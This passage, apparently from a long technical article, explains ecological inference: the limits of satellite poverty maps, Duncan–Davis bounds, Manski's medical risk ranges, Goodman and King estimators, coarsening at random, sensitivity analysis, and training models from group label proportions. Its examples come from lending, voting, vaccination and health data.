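If the map explains 75% of the differences between neighbourhoods, and neighbourhoods account for 40% of the differences between households, the map explains 30% of the differences between households.

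An R² of 0.75 is about the best that current maps achieve, even for neighbourhoods. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, reached it with about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries, scored from 0 to 100 by the assets their households own. With a poverty line at 20, the model put 20.1% of the poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13.3% of the others below it. The 13.3% is a share of all the neighbourhoods that were not poor. As a share of the neighbourhoods marked as poor, the same errors come to about 23%, calculated from the overall error rate of 15.7%.

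Some of these errors have a predictable direction because the predictions are too close to the average. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, trained a similar model and found that a 10-point difference in true wealth produced only a 7.9-point difference in predicted wealth. Training to minimize squared error causes this. If an image could show a rare village that scores 80 or one of many that score 70, predicting close to 70 gives the smaller error on average. Suppose the average score is 32. A village with a true score of 18 would have a predicted score of about 32 − 0.79 × 14 = 20.9, and a programme with a cut-off at 20 would miss it.

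An analyst can correct the predictions by fitting the line prediction = k × truth + m on surveyed villages that the model has not seen, then replacing each prediction with (prediction − m) / k. This helps when comparing averages over many villages, for example to find out whether an aid project worked. It helps much less with choosing villages because it leaves their order unchanged, so a programme that pays the poorest 1,000 would pick the same ones. With k at 0.79, it also enlarges the random error in each prediction by about 27%.

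Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, measured the errors that matter to a programme with a fixed budget. They combined phone and satellite data to rank Sri Lanka's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions by poverty. In districts held out of training, the ranking identified 83% of the poorest quarter of divisions, so it missed 17% of them, and 17% of the divisions it selected were not in the poorest quarter. Ranking by darkness at night identified 55%. When the researchers held out a whole province instead, the results varied widely between provinces, and in the war-affected Northern Province the model missed 54% of the poorest quarter.

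These errors are for areas, and they are measured against an asset index from the 2012 census. That index identifies only 17 of the 25 districts that are poorest by a consumption-based measure. Algama and colleagues warn against treating area scores as labels for households, and propose using the ranking to decide where to send surveyors. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) reports that existing wealth-mapping approaches often miss local differences and lose accuracy when applied to later years.

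### When targeting by area is reasonable

Governments that target payments by area often have no better option. They can do it within days and without a questionnaire, and residents can't easily misrepresent how poor a whole region is. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates the cost of the lost accuracy, using surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people. Cutting extreme poverty to 1% in each country would cost $211 billion a year if governments set payments by household characteristics such as housing materials. Using only the region, and whether it is urban or rural, would cost 45% more, or about $306 billion. Paying everyone in a country the same amount would cost more still, at roughly $370 billion. In Togo, payments based on satellite data alone would cost 18% more than payments based on household data and 24% less than uniform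 payments.

In the Togo calculation, collecting household data would add $16 million in costs but save $272 million in payments, so the saving on questionnaires is a weaker argument for area targeting than it seems. Area targeting makes most sense in an emergency, or when payments are too small to justify collecting household data. When payments are large and there is time to prepare, a government should normally collect it.

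Either way, a small sample of individuals is enough to measure the error. Suppose the auditor in the example of 1,000 people instead had a large population with the same rates and interviewed 400 people at random. About 80 would be poor, and the estimated exclusion error of 60% would have a margin of error of plus or minus about 11 percentage points. With 2,000 interviews, the margin would shrink to about 5 points. Interviewing clusters of neighbours is cheaper but usually gives a wider margin for the same number of people.

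A sample can also show where not to rely on the map. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson and colleagues used surveyed neighbourhoods to set a margin around the poverty line, and left a neighbourhood unclassified if its predicted range crossed the line. This cut both error rates to 5%. They classified 69% of neighbourhoods and recommended surveying the other 31%. The 5% holds on average, not for each neighbourhood, and only if the surveyed neighbourhoods resemble those where the programme will run. It also applies to neighbourhood averages, so a programme that pays individuals would need to interview individuals to find its own error.

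## Bounding what group totals can say about individuals

Sometimes nobody can collect even a small sample of individuals. A lender, for example, can't interview the borrowers behind another bank's published totals. The totals still limit the possible rates, and in 1953 the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed how to calculate the lowest and highest rates consistent with the totals. These limits, called the Duncan–Davis bounds, require no assumption about how people behave.

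### Deriving the bounds

The bounds follow from the accounting identity, y = x · r + (1 − x) · o. Solving for the renters' default rate, r, gives

r = (y − (1 − x) · o) / x

The lender knows the share of renters, x, and the district's default rate, y, but not the owners' rate, o, which must lie between 0 and 1. If no owner defaulted, renters account for every default and r = y / x. If every owner defaulted, r = (y − (1 − x)) / x. Either result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which is impossible for a rate, so the full bounds are

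max(0, (y − (1 − x)) / x) ≤ r ≤ min(1, y / x)

The table applies them to the two districts from the start and to a third district where 90 of 100 residents rent.

| | Renters | Owners | Defaults | Renters' default rate | Owners' default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 0–50% | 0–12.5% |
| District 2 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0–33% | 0–50% |
| Districts 1 and 2 | 80 | 120 | 30 | 0–37.5% | 0–25% |
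| District 3 | 90 | 10 | 30 | 22–33% | 0–100% |

In districts 1 and 2 together, between 0% and 37.5% of renters defaulted. Each default belongs to either a renter or an owner, so the owners' rate must be 25% if no renters defaulted and zero if 37.5% of them did. The renters' rate could therefore be anywhere from 25 percentage points below the owners' to 37.5 points above it.

District 3 is much more informative about renters. It has only 10 owners, so renters must account for at least 20 of its 30 defaults.

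An analyst should calculate the bounds for each area before combining the areas. If districts 1 and 3 were merged first, the merged area would have 90 owners and 40 defaults. Owners could account for all 40, so the lower limit for renters would be zero. When the districts are kept separate, at least 20 of the defaults in district 3 must belong to renters, which puts the lower limit for the 110 renters at 18%.

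The bounds hold only if x and y are accurate and describe the same people. A census count of renters combined with one bank's count of defaults among its own customers does not satisfy the identity.

### What makes a range narrow

The width of the range for renters in one district is

min(x, 1 − x, y, 1 − y) / x

The width of the range for the renters' default rate is the smallest of four shares (renters, owners, people who defaulted and people who did not) divided by the share who rent. The range is narrow when almost everyone in the area rents, or when almost everyone has the same outcome. But if renters are the smallest of the four shares, the width is 1, and their default rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

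An example from Duncan and Davis, reproduced in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference* (Cho and Manski, 2008), shows that the same totals can narrowly bound the rate for one group and leave the rate for another unbounded. In Chicago in 1940 there were 409,853 employed women, of whom 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were nonwhite. If every nonwhite woman had worked in domestic service, 6,073 of the domestic workers would have been white, and if none had, all 33,674 would have been. Between 1.6% and 8.8% of employed white women therefore did this work, while the range for employed nonwhite women is 0% to 100%.

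Citywide totals give the least information about small groups, which is a problem for anyone auditing an AI system for harm to a minority. Figures for small areas help if the minority is concentrated in a few of them and forms a majority there.

A narrow range can also mislead when the outcome is rare. Suppose 1% of benefit claimants in every area commit fraud and half of claimants rent. The fraud rate among renters must then be between 0% and 2%, but renters could have committed all of the fraud or none of it.

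### What a range means for one person

The range of 22–33% in district 3 bounds the default rate for renters as a group. Between 20 and 30 of the 90 renters defaulted, but the totals don't show which ones. A bound determines an individual's outcome only when it fixes the group's rate at 0% or 100%, as in a district with no defaults.

The Duncan–Davis range differs from a survey's margin of error. A survey's margin shrinks as the sample grows, but the range stays the same however many people live in the district, provided the shares don't change. The totals also give no reason to prefer the middle of the range to its ends, whereas values near the middle of a survey's margin usually fit the survey best.

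The range also doesn't apply to a narrower group, such as renters with steady jobs. Their default rate could be well below 22%.

### When a known risk leaves out a fact

Doctors often face this last problem. A statistical tool gives the risk for patients with certain characteristics, but the doctor knows something about the patient that the tool doesn't use. Manski (2018) treats this as ecological inference in *Credible ecological inference for medical decisions with personalized risk assessment*. The patients whom the tool groups together correspond to the district, and the extra fact corresponds to renting. Manski notes that a lender is in the same position if a credit score uses an applicant's assets and debts but not their employment.

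Manski gives the example of a 40-year-old white woman with certain characteristics, including no close relatives who have had breast cancer. The US National Cancer Institute's risk tool, which doesn't account for alcohol use, puts her lifetime risk of invasive breast cancer at 9%. In a national survey, 3.4% of women were heavy drinkers, meaning they had five or more drinks on at least five days in the past month. Manski assumes that the same share of women like this patient drink heavily and that the 9% figure is correct.

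| What the doctor assumes about drinking and risk | Risk for women who are not heavy drinkers | Risk for heavy drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.8–9.3% | 0–100% |
| Heavy drinkers' risk is at least as high as other women's | 5.8–9% | 9–100% |
| The same, and other women's risk is at least 8% | 8–9% | 9–37% |

The first row gives the Duncan–Davis bounds. They are narrow for most women but too wide to be useful for heavy drinkers, because that group is too small to affect the average much.

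The 8% floor narrows the range for heavy drinkers because the two groups' risks must average out at 9%. If the other 96.6% of women have a risk of at least 8%, heavy drinkers' risk can be at most (0.09 − 0.966 × 0.08) / 0.034, or 37%. A floor of 7% would raise that limit to 66%, so a doctor would need good evidence for the 8%, which Manski offers only as an illustration.

Manski's other example is the remaining life expectancy of 50-year-old men. For an outcome measured in years, the limits come from supposing that the men with high blood pressure are either the shortest-lived or the longest-lived members of their group. Non-Hispanic white men live 29.7 more years on average, and a third of them have high blood pressure. Remaining life expectancy is between 15.6 and 42 years for those with high blood pressure and between 23.8 and 36.4 years for those without it.

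Manski then adds the assumptions that high blood pressure isn't associated with a longer life and that white men live between 0 and 2.5 years longer than Black men with the same blood pressure status. These assumptions narrow the ranges for white men to 16.3–25.4 years with high blood pressure and 31.9–36.4 years without it, a difference of at least 6.5 years.

This finding depends almost entirely on the 2.5-year limit. White men live 3.1 years longer than Black men overall. If at most 2.5 of those years separate men with the same blood pressure status, at least 0.6 must come from high blood pressure being more common among Black men (42.6% against 33.4%). That difference of 9.2 percentage points can only produce 0.6 years if men without high blood pressure live about 6.5 years longer than men with it. Had Manski allowed 3.1 years instead of 2.5, the minimum difference between men with and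 without high blood pressure would have been zero.

A range can be enough for a decision. If a treatment is worthwhile only above a 10% risk of cancer, it is not worthwhile for women who are not heavy drinkers, whose risk is 5.8–9.3%, but it may or may not be for heavy drinkers, whose risk is 9–37%.

Manski proposes software that would ask doctors for limits of this kind and calculate the resulting range. He is responding to psychological research which found that statistical predictions usually beat doctors' own judgments, even when the doctors had extra information. Giving limits demands less of doctors than giving a precise risk, but the method still depends on them choosing sound limits, and the same research gives some reason to doubt that they would.

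### Monotone ecological inference

An analyst may find it easier to defend the direction of a relationship than a number such as 8% or 2.5 years. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2026), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, narrow the bounds using only the signs of two associations:

- **The between-group association** compares members of different groups in the same area. In the lending example it is positive if renters default more than owners in the same district.
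- **The within-group association** compares members of the same group in different areas. It is positive if renters, or owners, default more where more people rent. This is a contextual effect, averaged over both groups.

In symbols, with Y for the outcome, X for group membership, N for the area and X_N for the group's share of that area, they are

δ_B = E[Cov(Y, X | N)] and δ_W = E[Cov(Y, X_N | X)]

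Each sign of the within-group association gives one limit on the gap between the groups' rates. If the association were zero, a straight line through the area totals would give the correct gap, 25 percentage points for districts 1 and 2. If the association is positive, the line overstates the gap, so 25 points is an upper limit.

If the between-group association were zero, renters and owners in the same district would default equally often, and the overall gap between them would come only from where they live. Assigning everyone their district's default rate gives average rates of 17.5% for renters and 13.3% for owners, a gap of 4.2 points. If the association is positive, 4.2 points is a lower limit on the gap.

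Elzayn and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption, contextual reinforcement, under which the two associations have the same sign but the analyst doesn't need to know which. The analyst can then infer the sign from the totals. If both associations were negative in districts 1 and 2, the gap would be negative too, and the totals would slope the other way. Both associations must therefore be positive, and the gap is between 4.2 and 25 points.

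When the assumption of contextual reinforcement fails, the answer may have the wrong sign. In the earlier table where no renter defaulted, renters default less than owners in each district, but owners default more where more people rent. The true gap, renters minus owners, is −25 points. The 1968 vote for Wallace followed the same pattern, so the assumption is risky wherever one group may react against another's presence.

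Elzayn and colleagues applied the method to COVID-19 vaccination in 3,115 US counties. For each county, they knew the share of residents who had received at least one dose by the end of 2021 and the Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote. They wanted to find the difference in vaccination rates between Republican voters and all other voters.

| Assumption | Republican rate minus other voters' rate, in percentage points |
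|---|---|
| None | −77.4 to +52.8 |
| Within counties, Republicans are vaccinated no more than others | −77.4 to −5.5 |
| Within each group of voters, vaccination is no higher where more people vote Republican | −47.9 to +52.8 |
| Contextual reinforcement | −47.9 to −5.5 |

Without an assumption, the county totals don't show which group had the higher vaccination rate. Assuming contextual reinforcement narrows the range of possible differences by 67% and implies that Republicans had the lower rate. An earlier version of the paper, Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), also gives ranges of 61–81% for Democrats and third-party voters combined and 33–56% for Republicans.

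The assumption is reasonable. If Republicans were more reluctant to be vaccinated, their neighbours of both parties would encounter more reluctance, and local politicians would have less reason to promote vaccines. Elzayn and colleagues also checked the signs of both associations by matching voter registrations to the health records of about 1.3 million people, and both were negative. The people in those records may not be typical of the country, which could make estimates of the gap's size unreliable, but the records may still be good enough to establish its direction.

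However, the county vaccination rate covers all residents, including children and adults who didn't vote, while the Republican share covers only voters. So even the range in the first row is guaranteed only if voters and other residents of a county were vaccinated at the same rate.

### An index computed from area data alone

The Duncan–Davis bounds apply to yes/no variables, such as whether a person defaults. In November 2026, Huang extended them to any two variables between 0 and 1, such as the share of income that a person spends on rent. The extension bounds the covariance, which measures how much two variables rise and fall together and depends on the average of their product.

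If two numbers lie between 0 and 1, their product can't exceed the smaller number, and it can't be less than zero or less than their sum minus one. In an area where the variables average a and b, the average product therefore lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). Combining the areas gives a range for the covariance across individuals. The width of that range is

index = sum over areas of p · min(a, b, 1 − a, 1 − b)

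where p is the area's share of the population. Huang suggests using this width as an "ecological fallacy index". It runs from 0, when the area data fix the covariance exactly, to 0.5, when both variables average one half in every area.

In an example with three equally large areas, the two variables average 0.2 and 0.3 in the first area, 0.5 and 0.5 in the second, and 0.8 and 0.7 in the third. The correlation between the area averages is +1, and the index is 0.3. If both variables are yes/no, the correlation across individuals could be anything from −0.33 to +0.87.

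For districts 1 and 2, the index is the average of 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15. Dividing it by the variance of renting, 0.4 × 0.6, gives 0.625, or 62.5 points, which is the width of the range found above for the gap between renters and owners (−25 to +37.5 points).

An auditor can calculate the index for every combination of group and outcome before anyone trains a model. A low value can be falsely reassuring. In the fraud example, the index is only 0.01, yet renters may have committed all of the fraud or none of it. The auditor should therefore also report the ranges for each group.

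### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Critics of the method say the ranges are usually too wide to answer the question. The vaccination study supports this criticism, and so does *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024), which found "very wide" bounds on gaps in pass rates. The bounds narrowed only slightly under the assumption that the pass rate either always rises or always falls with a characteristic. A stronger assumption, that the relationship is the same everywhere, conflicted with the data.

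Cho and Manski accept that tight bounds on every quantity are rare in practice. They reply that a wide range shows how much an estimate depends on its assumptions, and that researchers who disagree about the assumptions can still agree on the range. This is a good reply for an audit. A lender who reports that renters' default rate is 25 points higher than owners' should also report that the totals allow a gap anywhere from −25 to +37.5 points, so the reader can see that even the direction of the gap depends on an assumption. But the reply doesn't help a lender who must decide today and has no other data.

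Such a lender could use a stronger assumption than the signs in monotone ecological inference. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) assumes that each group's average rate changes linearly with its share of the local population. Suppose a candidate wins 10% of the vote in every precinct, and the precincts' Black share is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The Duncan–Davis bounds put the candidate's support among Black voters between 1% and 19%. In precincts with almost no Black voters, white support must be close to 10%. The line for white support has to start there and stay within the bounds everywhere, so it can't be steep. This narrows the range for Black voters to 6.7%–13.3%.

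The published version of *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* tests the method on 8,430 real sets of group totals for which the true answer is known. A fit check accepted 88% of these sets. In those, the method narrowed the bounds by about 44% on average, and the narrower bounds still contained the true answer about 99% of the time. For the other 12%, the method falls back on the Duncan–Davis bounds.

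These results are impressive, but the data sets in the 2018 version cover subjects such as literacy, voter registration and mortality, and loan defaults may behave differently. A lender who assumed the method was 99% reliable for its own districts would be applying a group's average to one of its members.

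## Estimating from group totals and testing the assumptions

A lender often needs a single default rate for renters rather than a range of 0–37.5%. Analysts get one by adding an assumption about how each group's rate varies between districts. Different assumptions give different rates from the same totals.

### Goodman's regression and the neighbourhood model

The most common method is Goodman's regression, which Leo Goodman described in 1953. The analyst plots each district's default rate against its share of renters, fits a straight line, and extends the line to 0% and 100% renters. In the two-district example, the default rate rises from 10% to 20% as the share of renters rises from 20% to 60%. Extending that line gives an estimated default rate of 5% for owners (at 0% renters) and 30% for renters (at 100% renters).

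The method allows renters' default rate to vary between districts, as long as the variation is unrelated to how many people rent there. The same must hold for owners' default rate. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that Goodman himself warned against taking this for granted.

Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1991) examined the use of this regression in a voting-rights suit against Los Angeles County and found that the data did not support its assumptions. They described an alternative, the neighbourhood model. Applied here, it assumes that renters and owners in the same district default at the same rate, which gives overall rates of 17.5% for renters and 13.3% for owners.

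| Estimated defaults | Renters, by regression | Owners, by regression | Renters, by neighbourhood model | Owners, by neighbourhood model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 6 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| District 2 | 18 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 8 of 40 |
| Both | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 120 (5%) | 14 of 80 (17.5%) | 16 of 120 (13.3%) |

Both methods reproduce the 10 defaults in district 1 and the 20 in district 2, so we can't tell from the totals which is right. The regression attributes the whole difference between the districts to who lives there, while the neighbourhood model attributes it to the districts themselves.

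Elzayn and colleagues prove that the two estimates of the gap between the groups always have a fixed ratio:

neighbourhood gap = regression gap × between-group share of the variance in renting

In the example, the variance in renting is 0.04 between districts and 0.24 in total. The between-district share is therefore one sixth, and one sixth of 25 points is 4.2 points. An auditor can calculate this share before anyone collects data on defaults. The choice of method matters a great deal when the share is one sixth, but hardly matters when it is close to 1, which happens when most districts are nearly all renters or nearly all owners.

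A credit score that gives every applicant the default rate of their postcode implicitly relies on the neighbourhood model. This model can generally hold at only one scale. If renters and owners default equally often within every street, they generally won't default equally often within the districts that contain those streets.

Goodman's regression has a different weakness. No district in the example has more than 60% renters, so estimating the rate for renters means extending the line past the data to 100% renters. With real data, this can give rates below 0% or above 100%.

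### King's model

King's 1997 model prevents impossible rates by combining the regression with the Duncan–Davis bounds. It treats the renters' rate r and the owners' rate o in each district i as a random draw from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that both rates stay between 0 and 1:

(rᵢ, oᵢ) ~ Normal(μ, Σ), restricted to 0 ≤ r ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ o ≤ 1

μ sets the centre of the distribution. Σ sets how much each rate varies between districts and whether the two rates tend to rise and fall together.

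The accounting identity limits each district to a line of possible pairs. For district 1 the line is o = 0.125 − 0.25r, which runs from a renters' default rate of 0% to one of 50%. The software first finds the μ and Σ that best fit the lines for all districts. Then it estimates each district's pair by averaging over the part of the distribution that lies on that district's line. Two districts would be too few for this method, because μ and Σ contain five unknown numbers.

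Unlike Goodman's regression, which gives only overall rates, the model also estimates each district's rates, and these estimates always stay within the bounds. When the model's assumptions hold, its overall estimates are often more accurate than the regression's too. But the model draws every district's rates from the same distribution, whatever the district's share of renters. It therefore relies on the same assumption as the regression, that a group's rate is unrelated to its local share.

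In a simulation by Kuriwaki and McCartan, the assumption held in 20 precincts and the true rate for one group was 50.8%. Regression gave 50.9% and King's model 51.1%. They then added a precinct where this group made up 90% of residents and had a rate of 100%. The true overall rate rose only to 53%, but the regression estimate was more than 40 percentage points too high, and King's model was not much better. A precinct like this has high leverage, meaning it strongly affects the slope of the regression line because it lies far from the others.

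### Coarsening at random

The 1968 vote for George Wallace in North Carolina is a real example of the same failure. For the regression to work there, white voters in mountain counties with few Black residents would have had to support Wallace as much as white voters in lowland counties with many. They supported him less, so the county totals make it look as if Black voters favored Wallace more than white voters did.

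An analyst might do better by comparing only counties that are alike in other ways, such as income and education. This requires an assumption called coarsening at random (CAR). In the lending example, it means that among districts with the same measured characteristics, renters' average default rate does not depend on how many people rent or how many people live there. In symbols, with Z for the measured characteristics, x for the share of renters and n for the number of residents,

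E[r | Z, x, n] = E[r | Z]

and the same must hold for owners. Goodman's regression and King's basic model assume this without any Z, a much stronger condition known as coarsening completely at random.

CAR closely resembles ignorability, an assumption researchers use to estimate the effects of medical treatments without an experiment. They assume that among patients of the same age and health, those who took a drug would have fared the same on average without it as those who didn't take it. In ecological inference, the share of renters takes the place of the drug. Both assumptions fail if there is an unmeasured confounder, such as local job losses that raise both renting and defaults. Kuriwaki and McCartan fairly argue that CAR is no less reasonable than ignorability, but ignorability is itself often doubtful.

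A software guide, seine's *Analyzing aggregate data*, illustrates CAR with Southern counties that had similar incomes, education, farming and urbanization in 1968, including one that was mostly Black and another that was overwhelmingly white. CAR requires white support for Wallace to have been about the same in both. If racial resentment was stronger among white voters in the mostly Black county, CAR fails despite the similarities on those measures. The guide says there are serious reasons to doubt the assumption in this case.

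Controlling for more characteristics makes CAR more plausible but can leave too little variation in group shares to estimate anything. Kuriwaki and McCartan give the example of controlling for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. Among counties where that share was similar, white support for Wallace might well be unrelated to the Black share of the population. But those counties also have similar Black shares, which leaves almost no variation to compare. Estimates of how men and women vote have this problem even before any characteristics are added, because nearly every area is about half male.

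### A semiparametric estimator

Even when an analyst has measured the right characteristics, their effects may not follow straight lines. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, propose an estimator that is semiparametric, meaning that it fixes only part of the formula in advance. Under CAR, the accounting identity implies that a district's expected default rate is

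f(Z) · x + g(Z) · (1 − x)

where f and g are the expected rates for renters and owners in a district with characteristics Z. The share of renters must therefore enter in a straight line, and only f and g need a flexible form. To estimate the rate for renters, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Fit f and g by regression, using curves or decision trees built from the characteristics. A penalty on large coefficients limits overfitting.
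2. Calculate a weight for each district such that the weighted average of the districts' default rates also estimates the renters' rate. These weights (the "Riesz representer") work like the weights that medical researchers use to make treated and untreated patients comparable.
3. Use the regression to predict each district's default rate if everyone there rented.
4. Average these predictions, counting each district in proportion to its number of renters.
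5. Multiply each district's prediction error (its actual default rate minus the fitted one) by its weight from step 2, and add the average of the results as a correction.

The correction makes the estimator "doubly robust", meaning that in large samples it gives the right answer if either the regression or the weights are correctly specified. This guarantee holds only if CAR is true. The correction can also push an estimate below 0% or above 100%.

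McCartan and Kuriwaki tested their new estimator on 1,000 simulated data sets that satisfied CAR once the analyst controlled for three characteristics. Without these controls, the typical error was 5.4 percentage points for Goodman's regression and 5.1 for King's model. With them, the errors fell to 1.4 and 1.6, and the new estimator's was 1.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from the controls. The new estimator's main advantage was its 95% confidence intervals, which contained the true value 99% of the time, compared with 86% for the regression with controls and 74% for King's model with controls.

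They also tested the new estimator on party registration in 1,759 Miami-area precincts, where Florida's voter file records each person's race and party. Regression without controls overestimated Republican registration by 9 points among both white and Hispanic voters, and gave negative rates for Black and Asian voters. With the full set of controls, the new estimator was off by 2 points for white voters, 0.4 for Hispanic voters and 2.5 for Black voters.

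The share of Hispanic adults who are of Cuban origin is one example of why controls matter. In census tracts where most Hispanic voters are of Cuban origin, 40% of Hispanic registrants are Republicans, compared with 24% elsewhere. Few analysts outside Miami would know to include this control, and an analyst studying loan defaults might miss an equally important one.

### Errors in North Carolina and in ticket splitting

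Kuriwaki and McCartan ran a similar test on the share of voters registered as Democrats in 2,465 North Carolina precincts. The results were much worse than in Miami. The "count model" in the table is a widely used method for elections with more than two parties.

| | White | Black | White–Black gap | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 19.5% | 73.8% | 54 points | 33.2% |
| Semiparametric estimator | 17.6% | 84.2% | 67 points | 28.7% |
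| Goodman's regression | 17.5% | 84.8% | 67 points | 8.1% |
| Count model | 17.8% | 83.3% | 66 points | 12.3% |
| King's model | 13.8% | 85.8% | 72 points | 85.9% |

Every method overestimated the gap between white and Black voters, mainly because Black voters are more likely to be Democrats in precincts where more of their neighbours are Black. These precincts have high leverage, so the estimates describe Black voters there better than those in mixed areas. Controlling for education, age and income in the semiparametric estimator barely improved the estimate of the gap.

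The estimate for Hispanic voters from King's model is off by 53 points. The model handles only two groups at a time, so Kuriwaki and McCartan had to compare Hispanic voters with everyone else combined. Hispanic voters are also a small minority in most precincts, so the method probably had to extrapolate far beyond the data. An auditor checking whether a system harms a small minority would face the same difficulty.

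An estimate can have a small standard error and still be far from the truth. King's estimate for Hispanic voters has a standard error of 1.1 points but is almost 50 standard errors from the true value. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample if the assumptions were true, so it can't show whether they are true.

The count model was also very sensitive to how the analysts set it up. They first grouped registered Libertarians, 0.6% of the population, with independents. When they made Libertarians a separate category, the estimated share of Black voters registered as Democrats fell from 83% to 42%.

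The second test concerned ticket splitting, or voting for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for the House of Representatives. Some US counties release anonymous records of whole ballots, which show how often this happens. In the 2020 records, 5.6% of Biden voters chose a Republican for the House and 4.8% of Trump voters chose a Democrat.

Kuriwaki and McCartan compared estimates of ticket splitting with the truth in 63 congressional districts. Regression without controls was off by an average of 3.4 points, a large error given that only about 5% of voters split their tickets, and almost every estimate was too low. Adding controls reduced the error modestly, to about that of King's model, whose estimates also tended to be too low. The full semiparametric estimator, including the correction step, had larger errors than the regression alone, but its confidence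 intervals were the most reliable of the six methods. The count model underestimated ticket splitting when it had two outcomes to estimate, but overestimated it by 18 points with four outcomes in an earlier version of the paper.

Wisconsin's 8th district shows how the regression goes wrong. More than 16% of Biden voters there voted for the Republican incumbent, Mike Gallagher, who ran ahead of Trump by a similar margin in every precinct. Regressing the Democratic House candidate's precinct vote share on Biden's gives a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of −0.05. These estimates imply that an impossible −5% of Trump voters and about 92% of Biden voters chose the Democrat for the House, which leaves at most 8% of Biden voters for Gallagher.

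Another, more general cause is that Biden and Trump voters both split their tickets least in precincts where almost everyone voted for their candidate, and these precincts have the most leverage in the regression. Controls can't do much about this because the confounder is the precinct's partisan make-up, and holding that constant removes the variation the regression needs. The method by Jiang and colleagues allows a group's rate to change with its local share, but it gives a range instead of a single number.

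In both tests, the methods exaggerated the differences between the groups, whether Black and white voters or Biden and Trump voters. Contextual reinforcement predicts this error, since a group's typical behaviour was stronger where the group was more concentrated.

### Sensitivity analysis

Outside tests like these, nobody knows the true rates, and the totals can sometimes show that CAR fails but can't prove that it holds. CAR is in doubt if an estimate falls outside the Duncan–Davis bounds or if, after controlling for Z, the outcome follows a curve rather than a straight line as the group's share rises. McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a formal test for such curves but warn that it can miss violations. The two-district estimates pass the bounds check because 30% is possible for renters in both districts, although the true rate could still be zero.

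An analyst can instead ask how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn the result. McCartan and Kuriwaki adapt a formula from causal inference that limits the error such a confounder could cause:

|error| ≤ ρ · S · C₁ · C₂

C₁² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the confounder explains, after accounting for the group shares and the measured characteristics. Roughly, C₂ increases with how much of the remaining variation in the group's local share the confounder explains. The analyst can estimate the scaling factor S from the data. The correlation ρ is at most 1, so setting it to 1 gives the worst case.

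To judge what values of C₁ and C₂ are realistic, the analyst removes each measured characteristic in turn and calculates how strong a confounder it would have been. Kuriwaki and McCartan did this for three estimates:

- **The Wallace vote.** Across eleven Southern states, the estimate put white support for Wallace 9.8 points below that of other voters, which has the wrong sign even after controlling for state, education, income and farming. Leaving out a confounder as strong as the state variable could cause an error of almost 100 points, so this estimate deserves no confidence.
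- **Party registration in North Carolina.** Leaving out any one measured characteristic could add an error of less than 10 points. A confounder would have to be far stronger than any of these to erase the gap between white and Black voters.
- **Ticket splitting.** The estimate was only about 1 point, so even a weak confounder could matter.

The North Carolina result supports the estimated direction of the gap but not its estimated size, which was still off by 10 points or more. This kind of benchmark also can't rule out a confounder stronger than any the analyst measured.

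The robustness value can summarize the analysis in a single number. McCartan and Kuriwaki estimated air pollution exposure from data on 31,853 US postal areas. Among people in households earning under $20,000 a year, non-white residents were exposed to 2 micrograms more fine particles per cubic metre of air than white residents. The robustness value was about 0.03, meaning that a confounder could erase the difference by explaining roughly 3% of the remaining variation in both pollution exposure and the areas' demographic makeup. A confounder as strong as poverty or education probably wouldn't change the sign of the difference, but one as strong as geographic location easily could.

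This is the most useful part of the method for a lender. An estimated gap should come with its bounds and its robustness value. If a confounder no stronger than local unemployment could erase the gap, the lender shouldn't act on the estimate.

### What a correct estimate leaves unknown

Suppose the regression is exactly right and 30% of renters default in both districts. Then 6 of the 20 renters in district 1 defaulted, but any of the 38,760 possible groups of 6 would fit the estimate equally well.

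Local estimates don't solve this, because they describe the renters in one district, not any particular renter. They are also less accurate than overall estimates. In the Miami test, typical errors for single precincts were 7.3 points for white voters, 9.7 for Hispanic voters and 14 for Asian voters. Adding precincts makes the overall estimate more precise but can't remove the local errors, because each new precinct adds its own unknown rates.

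## Training a model on group totals to judge individuals

An estimated default rate for renters gives every renter the same number, but a developer usually wants a model that scores each applicant from details such as income and past debts. The developer may have those details for every past borrower but know only the share of each group that defaulted, not which members did. Researchers call the problem of training a model to label individuals from such data "learning from label proportions". They call the groups "bags", and the label proportion is the share of positive cases (here, defaults) in each bag.

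The developer has more information than the analyst who knew only how many people in each district rented. The developer's records show who rents, and only the individual defaults are missing.

Privacy rules are the main reason for training this way. Advertisers want to predict which users will buy something after seeing an ad. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) explains that Apple's reporting system gives advertisers only total purchases, for example by campaign, and that Google proposed a similar system for Chrome and Android. Totals alone are weak privacy protection, because if everyone in a group bought the product, or nobody did, the total reveals whether each person bought it.

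### Matching the average prediction

The usual method is proportion matching. The model predicts a probability for each member of a batch, the software averages these predictions, and training reduces the difference between that average and the known share. With k members in each batch, h(x) for the prediction given a person's details x, and a for the batch's share of positives, training minimizes

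sum over batches of loss( (1/k) · Σ h(x), a )

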